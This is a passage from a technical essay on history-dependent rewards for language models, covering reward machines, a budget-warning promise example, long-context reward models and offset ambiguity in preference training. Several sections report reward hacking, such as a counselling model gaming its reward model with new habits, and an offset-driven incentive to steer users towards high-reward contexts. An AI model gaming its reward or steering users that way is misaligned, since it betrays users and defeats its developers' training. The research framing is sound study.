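A language model's state usually contains much more information than a position on a grid. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the state as all the tokens so far, and each action adds one more. For agents that use software tools, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly defines the state as the prompt plus every tool call and output so far. Different conversations therefore always end in different states, unlike routes on a grid, which can end in the same cell.

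This makes it easy to express any ordering of conversations. Suppose all possible conversations of some fixed length are ranked in any way, with ties allowed. The reward can be zero until the last step, and then a number that is higher the better the conversation ranks. This reward is Markov because the final state and action contain the whole conversation. Discounting multiplies every total by the same factor, so the totals follow the ranking.

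In the budget example, the last step now has four state-action combinations instead of two, so Alice can give each one its earlier score of 1 or 0 as its reward. The equation V12 + V21 = V11 + V22 no longer holds, because a silent edit can receive different rewards after different transcripts.

Giving reward only at the end is also common. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token of a reply gets zero reward except the last, which gets the score of the complete reply. Bowling and colleagues mention another option, which is to reward each step with the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant.

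Theorem 4.1 is therefore not evidence that a reward model given the full transcript cannot represent promises or loyalty. The theorem does apply when the state omits the relevant event, for example because a developer has cut off the start of a long conversation. The construction also ranks only conversations, and some tasks that concern a policy as a whole cannot be expressed even with full transcripts. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines related tasks.

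Abel and colleagues knew that rewards could depend on history, but they gave several reasons for setting such rewards aside. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, and in fields such as economics and biology a reward usually represents the immediate worth of a state of affairs. The researchers also took the environment and its states as given, and asked whether a history-based reward would require changing the states too.

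The most serious reason against rewards over histories is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 positions, but ten moves in four directions allow more than a million sequences. A conversation with two possible replies at each of forty turns has about 1.1 trillion possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubted that a reward over so many histories is a reasonable target for learning.

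The objection is strongest against a learner that must find a separate reward for every history, since it would almost never see the same history twice. A language model can apply what it learned from one transcript to similar ones, although Zhou and Li's tests showed that reward models often misjudge even a short prompt. The construction above does not help a model generalize, because it assigns a number to each conversation without identifying what the good ones have in common.

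Most of the history may also be irrelevant to the value in question. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) derives the smallest memory that a given history-dependent preference needs. Roughly, two histories can share one memory state if they lead to the same present situation and the preference over possible continuations is the same after both. For the budget promise, a single bit could record whether the assistant still owes the user a warning.

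## Reward machines and other rewards that remember

A designer who adds such a bit to the state must also define when it changes. Working on automated planning, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove noted in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that it is often hard to work out by hand how much history a state must hold to make a reward Markov. They let designers describe the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, and their algorithm built the larger set of states from that description.

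### Formulas about the past

Their logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Previously f" is true if f was true one step ago, and "once f" is true if f has been true at any step so far. "f since g" is true if g was true at some step and f has been true at every step after that. The designer assigns a number to each formula, and the reward at each step is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true at that step.

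Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Representing Rewards with PLTL*, go through some useful patterns. To reward every f that follows a command c, a designer writes "f and once c". To reward only the first f after each command, the formula is "f and previously (not f since c)". If c is the budget promise and f is a flagged edit, the second formula rewards the first flagged edit after each promise. A penalty for breaking the promise could be

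silent edit and ((no flagged edit and no release) since promise): −1,

where a release is a message in which the user tells the assistant that it need not give the warning.

A single true-or-false variable, updated at each step, is enough to check this formula without rereading the transcript. This works because "f since g" is true now exactly when either g is true now, or f is true now and "f since g" was true one step ago. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), Bacchus and colleagues add variables of this kind to the state, which makes the reward Markov.

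Their 1996 algorithm listed every expanded state. It could find the smallest sufficient set, but the list grows exponentially with the number of variables in the problem. The 1997 method avoids the list and lets the planning algorithm ignore irrelevant history. Suppose an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If a storm makes every delivery too risky, the planner doesn't need to track when the order arrived.

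The logic cannot express every condition on the past. For example, no formula can specify a reward for taking equal numbers of steps left and right, because that would require a count with no upper limit. A rule of gratitude under which an assistant returns exactly as many favours as it has received would require the same kind of count.

### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the formulas with a small automaton. In the simple form that the same group defined in *Reward Machines* (2020), it consists of:

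- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u0 and possibly some final states;
- a set P of events, such as "the agent has reached the coffee";
- a transition function δu, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred;
- a reward function δr, which gives a number for each such transition.

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment. It takes the old state, the action and the new state from the agent's latest step, and returns the events in P that occurred.

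In their main example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u0 and moves to u1 when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns one point and the task ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no points. Reaching the office therefore earns a point only if the robot has already collected the coffee, although its position is the same either way.

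### A machine for the budget promise

The reward machine for the budget promise tracks four events: the assistant promises a warning, the user releases it from the promise, the assistant makes a flagged edit, and the assistant makes a silent edit. The machine has five states. It starts in "none", is in "open" while the assistant owes a warning, and can then move to "released", "kept" or "broken".

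| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none or released | promise | open | 0 |
| none or released | silent edit | unchanged | 1 |
| none or released | flagged edit | unchanged | 0 |
| open | release | released | 0 |
| open | flagged edit | kept | 1 |
| open | silent edit | broken | 0 |

Anything else leaves the machine in its current state and earns no reward. The rewards match the scores of 1 and 0 that we gave the four histories earlier. In a conversation with one edit, the assistant can earn one point with or without a promise, so it gains nothing by making easy promises or by refusing to make any.

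Two transcripts can both begin with the promise and end with the same silent edit. In the first, the user's only message in between is a question about the layout. In the second, the user writes, "Just correct any figures that are wrong."

| Step | First transcript | Reward | Second transcript | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant promises a warning | none → open | 0 | none → open | 0 |
| User's message | open → open | 0 | open → released | 0 |
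| Assistant edits silently | open → broken | 0 | released → released | 1 |

The same reply gets a reward of 0 in the first transcript and 1 in the second. If the reward depended only on whether the assistant had ever made a promise, it would be the same in both.

The next machine state and the reward depend only on the current machine state and the latest events, which the labelling function extracts from the latest step. The reward is therefore Markov in the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. Any policy has the same expected reward in this expanded problem as in the original one with the machine attached, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply. Because the machine adds to the states, the theorem of Abel and colleagues about inexpressible tasks does not apply.

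The agent must know u as well. Otherwise it would face situations that look identical but reward different actions.

An explicit machine also lets an algorithm learn more from each experience. After a silent edit in "open", the algorithm can look up what the edit would have earned in "released" and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues build this into their learning method and prove that the method finds an optimal policy in the limit when the agent stores a separate value for each pair of state and action. For a language model, though, a developer would also have to rewrite the transcript to include the release.

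All of this requires a lot of prior knowledge. The designer must choose the events, machine states, transitions and rewards, and supply a labelling function that detects the events.

### Learning the memory from scores

An agent can learn the machine's transitions and rewards instead. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), the agent tries chosen sequences of events, records the rewards, and proposes a machine that fits them. It then tests more sequences to look for one on which the proposed machine is wrong. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. However, the agent must be able to start over at any time, and it still needs a labelling function, so the designer must still list the events.

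Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, do without the list. They assume that the total score of a trajectory is

G = sum over t of R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1)), with h_(t+1) = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

Here h is a hidden state that accumulates information over the trajectory, like the state of a reward machine. It might represent something in the environment or the mood of the person judging. The training data contain only each trajectory's total score. A recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next, has to learn both how h changes and how it affects the reward.

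They tested this on five simulated tasks. In the first four, an agent moves around a square to reach a treasure zone, and the environment's state records only its position:

- Timer: the treasure costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step afterwards.
- Moving: the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- Key: the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
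- Charger: the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- Lunar Lander: a spacecraft must rest on a landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

The Key task most resembles a promise, because one earlier event determines whether a later act has any value. A model without memory predicted total scores in this task with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three models with memory. In the model with the best average performance across the tasks, the hidden states with and without the key formed separate groups, although the network was given no explicit information about the key.

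Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the learned hidden state. With the best design, these agents nearly matched agents given the true rewards and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents with the true rewards but no hidden state performed poorly, which confirms that the policy needs the memory too.

A program, rather than people, computed exact total scores for several thousand trajectories per task. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find it easier to compare trajectories than to score them. To imitate human error, they swapped some of the scores between trajectories. On nearly all measures, the best design outperformed the memoryless model with correct labels until at least 30 per cent of its own labels were swapped.

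Their set-up also assumes that the hidden state does not affect what happens next in the environment. A promise in a conversation usually does, since a user who expects a warning may stop checking the figures.

### How people judge clips

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human comparisons. The judge watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The standard method adds up a Markov reward for each step and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues replace each total with

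w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_H·r_H,

where H is the number of steps in the clip. The reward r_t depends on everything up to step t, so an earlier event can change the value of a later one. The weight w_t depends on the whole clip, including what happens after step t. They introduced the weights because people tend to judge an experience by its most striking moments. In the maze clips they examined, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

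For each task, the researchers themselves judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips. In four maze tasks, robots trained on the resulting rewards reached an average score of 49, compared with 20 for a Markov reward and 24 for a recurrent network that gave every step equal weight. Robots trained on the benchmark's own reward reached 59. The three learned rewards differed much less on robot-arm tasks, where success rates were 75, 73 and 69 per cent in the same order.

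These scores do not show that the judges' preferences depended on history. The new model also did well when a program generated the preferences from a Markov reward, and Kim and colleagues suspect that access to history helps the model give the robot more useful guidance during the task. In a more telling experiment, they used 300 human comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump, which a robot with a Markov reward failed to learn. The reward has to reflect how many rotations the robot has completed, which cannot be determined from its current position.

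The weights help fit the judges' choices, but the robot trains only on the rewards r_t. If judges consider a broken promise the most important moment in a conversation, a similar reward model could capture much of that importance in w_t, which would not be used to train the policy.

People may also look beyond the rewards in a clip for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare the usual assumption, that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards, with the idea that they prefer the one with less regret. Regret measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, it is

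regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onwards. Suppose each step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal, and the agent starts ten steps away. If it takes two steps towards the goal, the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. If it takes two steps away from the goal, the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent between them.

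To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and the roads had small costs. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

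Regret changes what a score means, but it does not make the reward depend on history. The underlying reward in these experiments is Markov, so two identical clips have the same regret whatever came before them. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge by regret, the model learns how good an action is compared with the best alternative, counting its later effects. They apply this to chat assistants, where each clip is a single reply.

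On this reading, a rater who sees the assistant promise to give a warning may already consider whether it will be able to keep that promise. The promise's score could then reflect some of its later consequences, even though training treats each turn as a separate episode. But this requires raters to look ahead, and the delivery game provides no direct evidence that they do so in conversations.

### Events in an open conversation

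On a grid, the robot's position shows whether it has reached the coffee. Newer methods still need events this easy to recognise. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) generate reward monitors from a temporal logic with degrees of truth, so an agent gets frequent feedback instead of a single reward for meeting the whole condition. Their framework works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but it relies on a labelling function.

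For the budget promise, a program could detect edits from the file's change log, but promises and releases are harder to detect. "I'll keep an eye on the figures" may or may not be a promise to give a warning, and "do whatever you think is best" may or may not release the assistant from one. A language model could label such messages, but its mistakes would persist in the machine's state. If it missed the promise in the first transcript above, the machine would still be in "none" at the end and would reward the silent edit. If a labeller is right about each event 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it would label every event correctly in only about 60 per cent of transcripts with ten events.

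The machine must also stay small. Tracking ten separate promises, each with the five states above, would take 5^10 states, or about 9.8 million. Following the 1997 approach of Bacchus and colleagues, the machine could instead store one variable per promise and never list the combinations. The commitment ledger that researchers tested with language models in 2026 is another explicit record of promises.

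A finite machine can still track only a limited number of promises at once. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory that can grow but gives access only to its most recent entry. A stack would suit promises that an assistant must settle in reverse order, such as when it promises to do a task and then promises a warning that it must give before finishing the task. It would not directly help when a user asks about the oldest of several promises first.

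A longer memory doesn't help with events that the designer left out. Users can confide in an assistant, do it a favour or rely on a casual remark, and any of these might change what it should do later. If Ross was right that merely entering a conversation carries an implicit promise not to lie, some obligations don't begin with a distinct event. A hidden state learned from scores could in principle pick up such cases without a list of events, but it would be harder to check. Early and colleagues could plot what their networks had stored because they knew in advance that two numbers were enough for each task, whereas nobody knows how many numbers would be enough for loyalty.

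A reward machine is therefore most practical for a narrow commitment involving events that are easy to recognise, such as warning a user before changing a budget. Designers can read the rule and test it on invented transcripts before training begins. To cover trust or loyalty in general, they would first have to decide which events matter, which is much of what they hoped to learn from people's judgments.

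## Reward models that read the whole transcript

A response-level reward model takes the whole conversation as input, so designers don't have to list the relevant events or define in advance what counts as a promise. If the prefix contains the promise and any release from it, the score of a silent edit can depend on both. This is the best answer to the objection that such models are atomistic, but experiments suggest that trained reward models' scores often depend little on the history.

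### Judging answers against long documents

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models judge answers that depend on a long context. To build their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, they took questions, long documents and reference answers from existing datasets. They had several language models answer the questions and ranked the answers with automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference summary. To make some answers clearly worse, they hid part of the document from the model answering, or added thousands of tokens of distracting text. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers and 900 larger ranking tasks, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

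The first tests covered four generative reward models, which write a verdict and an explanation instead of returning a number. The tasks were synthetic reasoning problems and questions about a single document. Most models did well when the context was under 1,000 tokens. Once it reached about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 English words, all four picked the better answer less than 50 per cent of the time. At 128,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored zero on the reasoning problems.

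Guessing gets half of the pairs right, so a score of zero needs another explanation. Tang and colleagues found that the models often broke the required output format, ignored the context, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Part of the collapse therefore came from models failing to produce a usable verdict, which cannot happen to a model that returns a number. The drop was less uniform across the full range of paired tasks. Llama 3.3 fell from 75 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 37 per cent at 128,000, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61 to 81 per cent. The mix of tasks changes with length, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length.

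Further training partly corrected the problem. In the first stage, Tang and colleagues cut each context down to the relevant passages, had a stronger model judge the answers using only those passages, and then restored the rest of the text. In the second, they trained the models to prefer verdicts that agreed with their explanations. One small reward model, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, improved from 27.5 to 43.7 on the whole benchmark. Guessing would score 37.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9. Two reward models that return a number gained only about 2 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that these were already accurate and that the long-context training set was too small to help them more.

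Developers could adapt this method to promises. Raters would judge a reply after reading only the promise and the latest exchange, and developers would then restore the forty messages in between. This works only if those messages wouldn't change the rating. If the user released the assistant from its promise in one of them, the label would be wrong for the full transcript.

The tasks in Long-RewardBench are question answering, summarizing, citing sources, coding, mathematics, safety and learning from examples. In most of them, the context matters because it contains information that the answer should use. An earlier promise matters differently because it changes which of two equally accurate replies is right. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark built from counselling dialogues that run over several sessions, is closer to an ongoing relationship. However, it compares several responses to the same dialogue,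 so a reward model could do well by recognising good counselling style without using what the client said in earlier sessions.

### Deleting the question and replacing it

A more direct way to test whether a model uses its context is to change the context. In their mathematics experiments, Xu and colleagues either deleted the problem statement, which hardly changed the results in the comparison described earlier, or replaced it with one from a different problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests in two of their set-ups. In the first, a reward model chose among 16 solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter model. In the second, another reward model chose among 8 solutions from a weak 1-billion-parameter model.

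| What the reward model read | Strong model, 16 solutions | Weak model, 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no choice) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution and the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The reward model added only 2.1 points in the first column, so removing or replacing the problem statement could not have made much difference there, even if the model relied on it. In the second column it added 10.4 points, of which it kept 7.4 without the problem statement and none with the wrong one. The reward model evidently checked solutions against the statement when it had one. Without it, the model could still judge whether the steps of a solution were consistent with each other.

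Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores reflect consistency more than an understanding of the problem. Their results on mathematics may not apply to promises, because a silent edit, unlike a worked solution, contains no trace of the relevant context.

### Why the comparisons may not teach history

In many preference pairs, one reply has a flaw that is visible without reading the conversation, such as a factual error, a rude remark or a missing step, so a reward model can predict the choice from the replies alone. Li and colleagues noticed that common datasets also contain many single-turn pairs, which have no earlier promise for the model to learn from.

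The budget example shows how weak the remaining incentive can be. Suppose only one transcript in a hundred contains the promise, instead of half. At the earlier rates of 88 per cent after the promise and 38 per cent without it, raters favour the flagged change 38.5 per cent of the time overall. A history-blind model fits this rate with a score difference of about −0.47, so it ranks the silent edit first even after the promise. Learning to use the promise would lower its average loss only from 0.666 to 0.661. With the promise in half of the transcripts, it would lower the loss by 0.14, more than 25 times as much.

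A promise also matters most when it overrides what raters would otherwise prefer, and language models are weak judges of such cases. *Omni-Reward* compared model accuracy when a written criterion agreed with the model's default choice and when it reversed that choice. Average accuracy fell by 26 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion reversed the default. These models were given the criterion, while a reward model must infer from an earlier promise that its default no longer applies.

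One remedy is to change the training objective so that the prompt has more influence. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a reply. They gave it four replies to each of 20,000 prompts. What the four have in common probably comes from the prompt, while length and flattery vary from one reply to the next. The squared reconstruction error, s, is low when a reply reflects the prompt well. They added it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

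loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k·(s_chosen − s_rejected)),

where k sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the chosen reply leads by 2 points and the new term is −1, because the chosen reply also fits the prompt better. The predicted probability is then 0.73 instead of 0.88, so training pushes the two scores further apart. When the chosen reply fits the prompt worse, the push is weaker.

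On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent for a model with 9 billion parameters and from 72.46 to 74.54 per cent for one with 2 billion. The larger model's accuracy at telling an on-topic reply from a long one that drifted off topic rose from 50 to 64 per cent.

Accuracy on safety questions fell for both models. A refusal is the right reply to a harmful request, but it reflects the request poorly. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by switching the new term off when the chosen reply reflected the prompt much less well than the rejected one. The flagged budget change could have the same problem. In the latest message, the user asks for a finished report, which the silent edit delivers and the flagged change delays. Lu and colleagues worked mainly with single-turn data and acknowledge that their method does not capture dependencies between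 turns.

Their decoder also gave the chosen reply the better fit in only 48.7 per cent of 300 preference pairs, which is about chance. By this measure, raters' choices did not depend on which reply reflected the prompt better. This would be expected if both replies usually address the request and raters choose between them on other grounds.

### When the history contains the model's own replies

A reward model that reads the history may still not penalize a reply for repeating earlier turns. Baldo and colleagues wondered whether longer conversations would stop their counselling model from opening most replies with "Okay", because the reward model's input would then include earlier turns with the same opening, and it might score the repetition lower.

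The counselling model continued each conversation for up to four replies, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply based on everything before it, including the counselling model's own earlier replies. The reward for the whole conversation was the average of these scores. This differs from training on judgments of whole conversations because the reward still comes from scores for single replies.

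The counselling model still learned to exploit the reward model. Its reward-model score kept rising, while its results on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, improved at first and then declined. It picked up some of the same habits as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions in one message.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs to the existing 30,000 or so, and in each new pair the rejected reply showed one of the known bad habits. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6 per cent against 78.5). The counselling model still learned to game it, mostly through new habits.

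These results show that putting a repetition in the prefix is not enough to make the reward model penalise it. They do not prove that the reward model ignored the history, since many of the habits could have earned high scores within a single reply. The psychologists whose choices trained the reward model had probably seen few conversations in which a counsellor began every message the same way. If so, the reward model had little chance to learn that a fifth "Okay" is worse than the first.

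A signal from outside the single conversation worked better. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 replies to 16 prompts and could write a penalty for a habit that recurred among them. This raised the average MindEval score late in single-reply training from 3.39 to 3.84, and it kept the score high in multi-turn training.

### Swapping one early turn

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a promise. A test that did so would use two transcripts that differ in a single early turn. In x1, the assistant makes the budget promise, and in x0 it makes a remark of similar length that commits it to nothing. Everything after that turn is the same, and so are the two final replies, the flagged change A and the silent edit B. The quantity to measure is

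change = [r(x1, A) − r(x1, B)] − [r(x0, A) − r(x0, B)].

Taking the difference within each transcript before comparing transcripts removes the prefix offsets, which would distort a direct comparison of r(x1, B) with r(x0, B). A history-blind model gives a change of zero. The model that fitted the raters in the budget example gives a change of 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. It ranks A first after the promise and B first without it.

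A model could still flip simply because it rewards replies that echo earlier text, since the promise and the flagged change both mention telling the user about budget figures. A third transcript, in which the user later releases the assistant from the promise, would expose this because it removes the duty but keeps the wording. Neither reply should mention the promise, because "as I promised" would sound odd in x0 whether or not promises matter. Testing several wordings of the promise would show whether the effect depends on particular phrases. The *RMGAP* benchmark includes two paraphrases of every prompt for a similar reason. Moving the promise further back would show how quickly its influence fades. People would also have to judge the same cases, since a reward model should flip only where they do.

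No 2026 study appears to have run this test on a promise. *DynaCF* (2026) does the reverse. It keeps the prompt and the rejected reply fixed, rewrites the style of the chosen reply, and measures how much the score difference changes and whether the preference flips. A flip is a fault in that test because only the style has changed.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reward models read four of a user's past choices between replies and then predicted the user's choice between two new ones. The researchers swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the past choices and left all other text alone. They kept only the cases in which the new labels implied the opposite choice between the new replies, so every initially correct prediction should have flipped. On average, only 14 per cent did.

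The models did use the past choices. In one setting, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but accuracy on new data was only 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising questions the user had asked before. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not consistently help. A method that turns each past choice into a small adjustment of the model's weights did much better, with 78 per cent of predictions flipping on average. The data therefore contained a usable signal that the models had missed when the choices were only in their context. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the users were simulated. Larger models might use a promise in plain words more easily than a list of labelled choices.

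In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) built matched histories of the kind the promise test needs, for software agents that use tools. Both histories in a pair led to the same step under evaluation, but all earlier steps were correct in one and at least one was wrong in the other. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a language model's internal states whether a step was correct. The classifiers were less accurate after a faulty history. When the right step was to repair an earlier mistake, classifiers that used the model's hidden states did no better than chance, and some tended to prefer a step that continued the mistake.

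These classifiers are not preference reward models, but the same bias would matter for promises. After a silent edit, admitting the breach departs from the assistant's earlier conduct, while carrying on as if nothing had happened is consistent with it. The swapped-turn test could cover this case by putting the breach in the transcript and comparing an admission with a reply that doesn't mention it. If a reward model failed the test, developers could add both versions of each transcript to its training data with the opposite reply chosen in each, since no score that depends on the replies alone can fit both.

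## Comparing replies to the same transcript: what it leaves unranked

The swapped-turn test uses the difference between the scores of two replies to the same transcript because training does not determine how scores compare across transcripts. A reward model could pass the test and still be no use for judging whether the assistant should have promised anything.

### A free constant for every prefix

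Let r(x, y) be a reward model's score and c(x) any function of the prefix alone, and define r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two replies A and B to the same prefix,

r'(x, A) − r'(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so r and r' give every recorded choice the same probability and have the same loss. More comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish them, even if c(x) differs for every prefix.

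*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes this freedom and also shows that learning depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each combination of prefix and reply and a line between any two points that a rater has compared. If raters only compare replies to the same prefix, no line joins two prefixes, so the values of all replies to one prefix can rise or fall by the same amount without affecting the values for other prefixes. Comparing a reply to one prefix with a reply to another would fix the relative level of the two sets of values. Connecting 1,000 prefixes would take at least 999 such comparisons, unless the model can generalize from fewer.

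### Why training on single replies can ignore the offset

RLHF usually looks for the policy with the highest expected score after a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference policy. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies every numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the offset cancels.

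Suppose that, after the budget promise, the flagged change scores 2.0 and the silent edit scores 0.0. Suppose also that the reference policy chooses them equally often and β is 1. The numerators are then in the ratio 7.4 to 1, so the best policy flags the change 88 per cent of the time. Adding an offset of 3 to both scores makes the ratio 148.4 to 20.1, which still gives 88 per cent.

The offset is harmless in this bandit set-up because the policy does not influence x. A high offset on some prompts raises the average score without favouring any reply. But when an assistant's replies become part of later prefixes and its reward is summed over several turns, it can increase that reward by reaching prefixes with high offsets.

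### A promise worth plus or minus three

In an example two-turn conversation, the assistant first either makes a promise or doesn't, and later performs well or badly. Raters who compare the two opening replies split evenly, so both replies score 0. Within each branch, raters prefer good performance to bad, and the reward model scores them +1 and −1. The table shows each conversation's total score for three possible offsets on the promise branch.

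| Conversation | Offset 0 | Offset +3 | Offset −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, then good performance | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Promise, then bad performance | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| No promise, then good performance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No promise, then bad performance | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three versions fit the comparisons equally well, because good performance scores two points more than bad performance in each branch. But with an offset of +3, promising is always the better first move, because even a broken promise earns more than good performance without a promise. With an offset of −3, promising is always the worse first move, because even a kept promise earns less than bad performance without a promise.

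Nobody asked the raters to compare making no promise with keeping or breaking one, so making no promise could rank above both, below both or between them.

An assistant needs this ranking to decide when to promise. In the budget example, an assistant that has promised nothing can simply correct the figure, while one that has promised a warning must remember to give it forty messages later. Suppose that the assistant always performs well without a promise, for a total of 1, and keeps a promise with probability p. Promising then has an expected total of

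p(1 + c) + (1 − p)(−1 + c) = 2p − 1 + c,

which is greater than 1 if p > 1 − c/2. If c is 0.2, the assistant should promise only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to keep its word. If c is 1, even odds are the threshold, and if c is 0, promising never gains anything. The offset therefore represents how much the promise is worth to the user, and comparisons within a prefix contain no information about it. The reward machine for the budget promise set this value to zero.

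Some offsets don't change which policies are optimal, even over several turns. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this is true of adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the conversation has ended. Without discounting, the additions along a path sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). Since Φ(end) is zero, this sum is −Φ(start) for every path from a given start.

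An offset of +3 on the promise branch would therefore be harmless if a third turn followed and every third-turn prefix containing the promise had an offset of −3. This conversation has only two turns, so no later offset can cancel it. Lowering the score of the promise itself by 3 would also balance the totals, but it would change the difference between the two opening replies and so contradict the raters' even split.

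Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn training used a kind of reward that offsets can distort, although their results do not show whether this happened. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warned of an incentive to steer users towards contexts with higher rewards. An arbitrary offset could also create this incentive, even if nobody thinks those contexts are better.

### Clips that began in different states

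In an influential early experiment, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. Unlike replies to the same transcript, the clips generally began in different states, because the researchers did not assume that they could reset the system to any state. They acknowledged that this made the comparisons harder to interpret.

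Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. They could also mark two clips as equally good or incomparable, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data. The reward model predicted the contractors' choices from the clips' total rewards in the usual way.

Comparisons between equally long clips leave one constant in the reward undetermined, because adding the same number to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the rewards to an average of zero. But a bonus for only some states would change the predicted preference whenever one clip contained more of those states than the other.

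Raters could settle the promise example with the same kind of comparison, between a broken promise and good performance after no promise. With an offset of +3, the scores are 2 and 1, so the reward model predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose the broken promise. With an offset of −3, the scores are −4 and 1, and it predicts that fewer than 1 per cent will. A few answers would show which offset is closer to the truth.

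The later language-model projects at OpenAI and Anthropic had raters compare replies to a shared prompt instead, probably for several practical reasons. A language model can answer the same transcript as often as a developer likes, with no simulator to reset. The rater reads the prompt only once, and ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs. Raters also avoid odd questions, such as whether a good recipe is better than a good legal summary. A developer who trains on one reply at a time needs only the ranking within each prompt. But these comparisons don't help judge whether the assistant should have steered the conversation to that transcript.

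### What offsets trained reward models have

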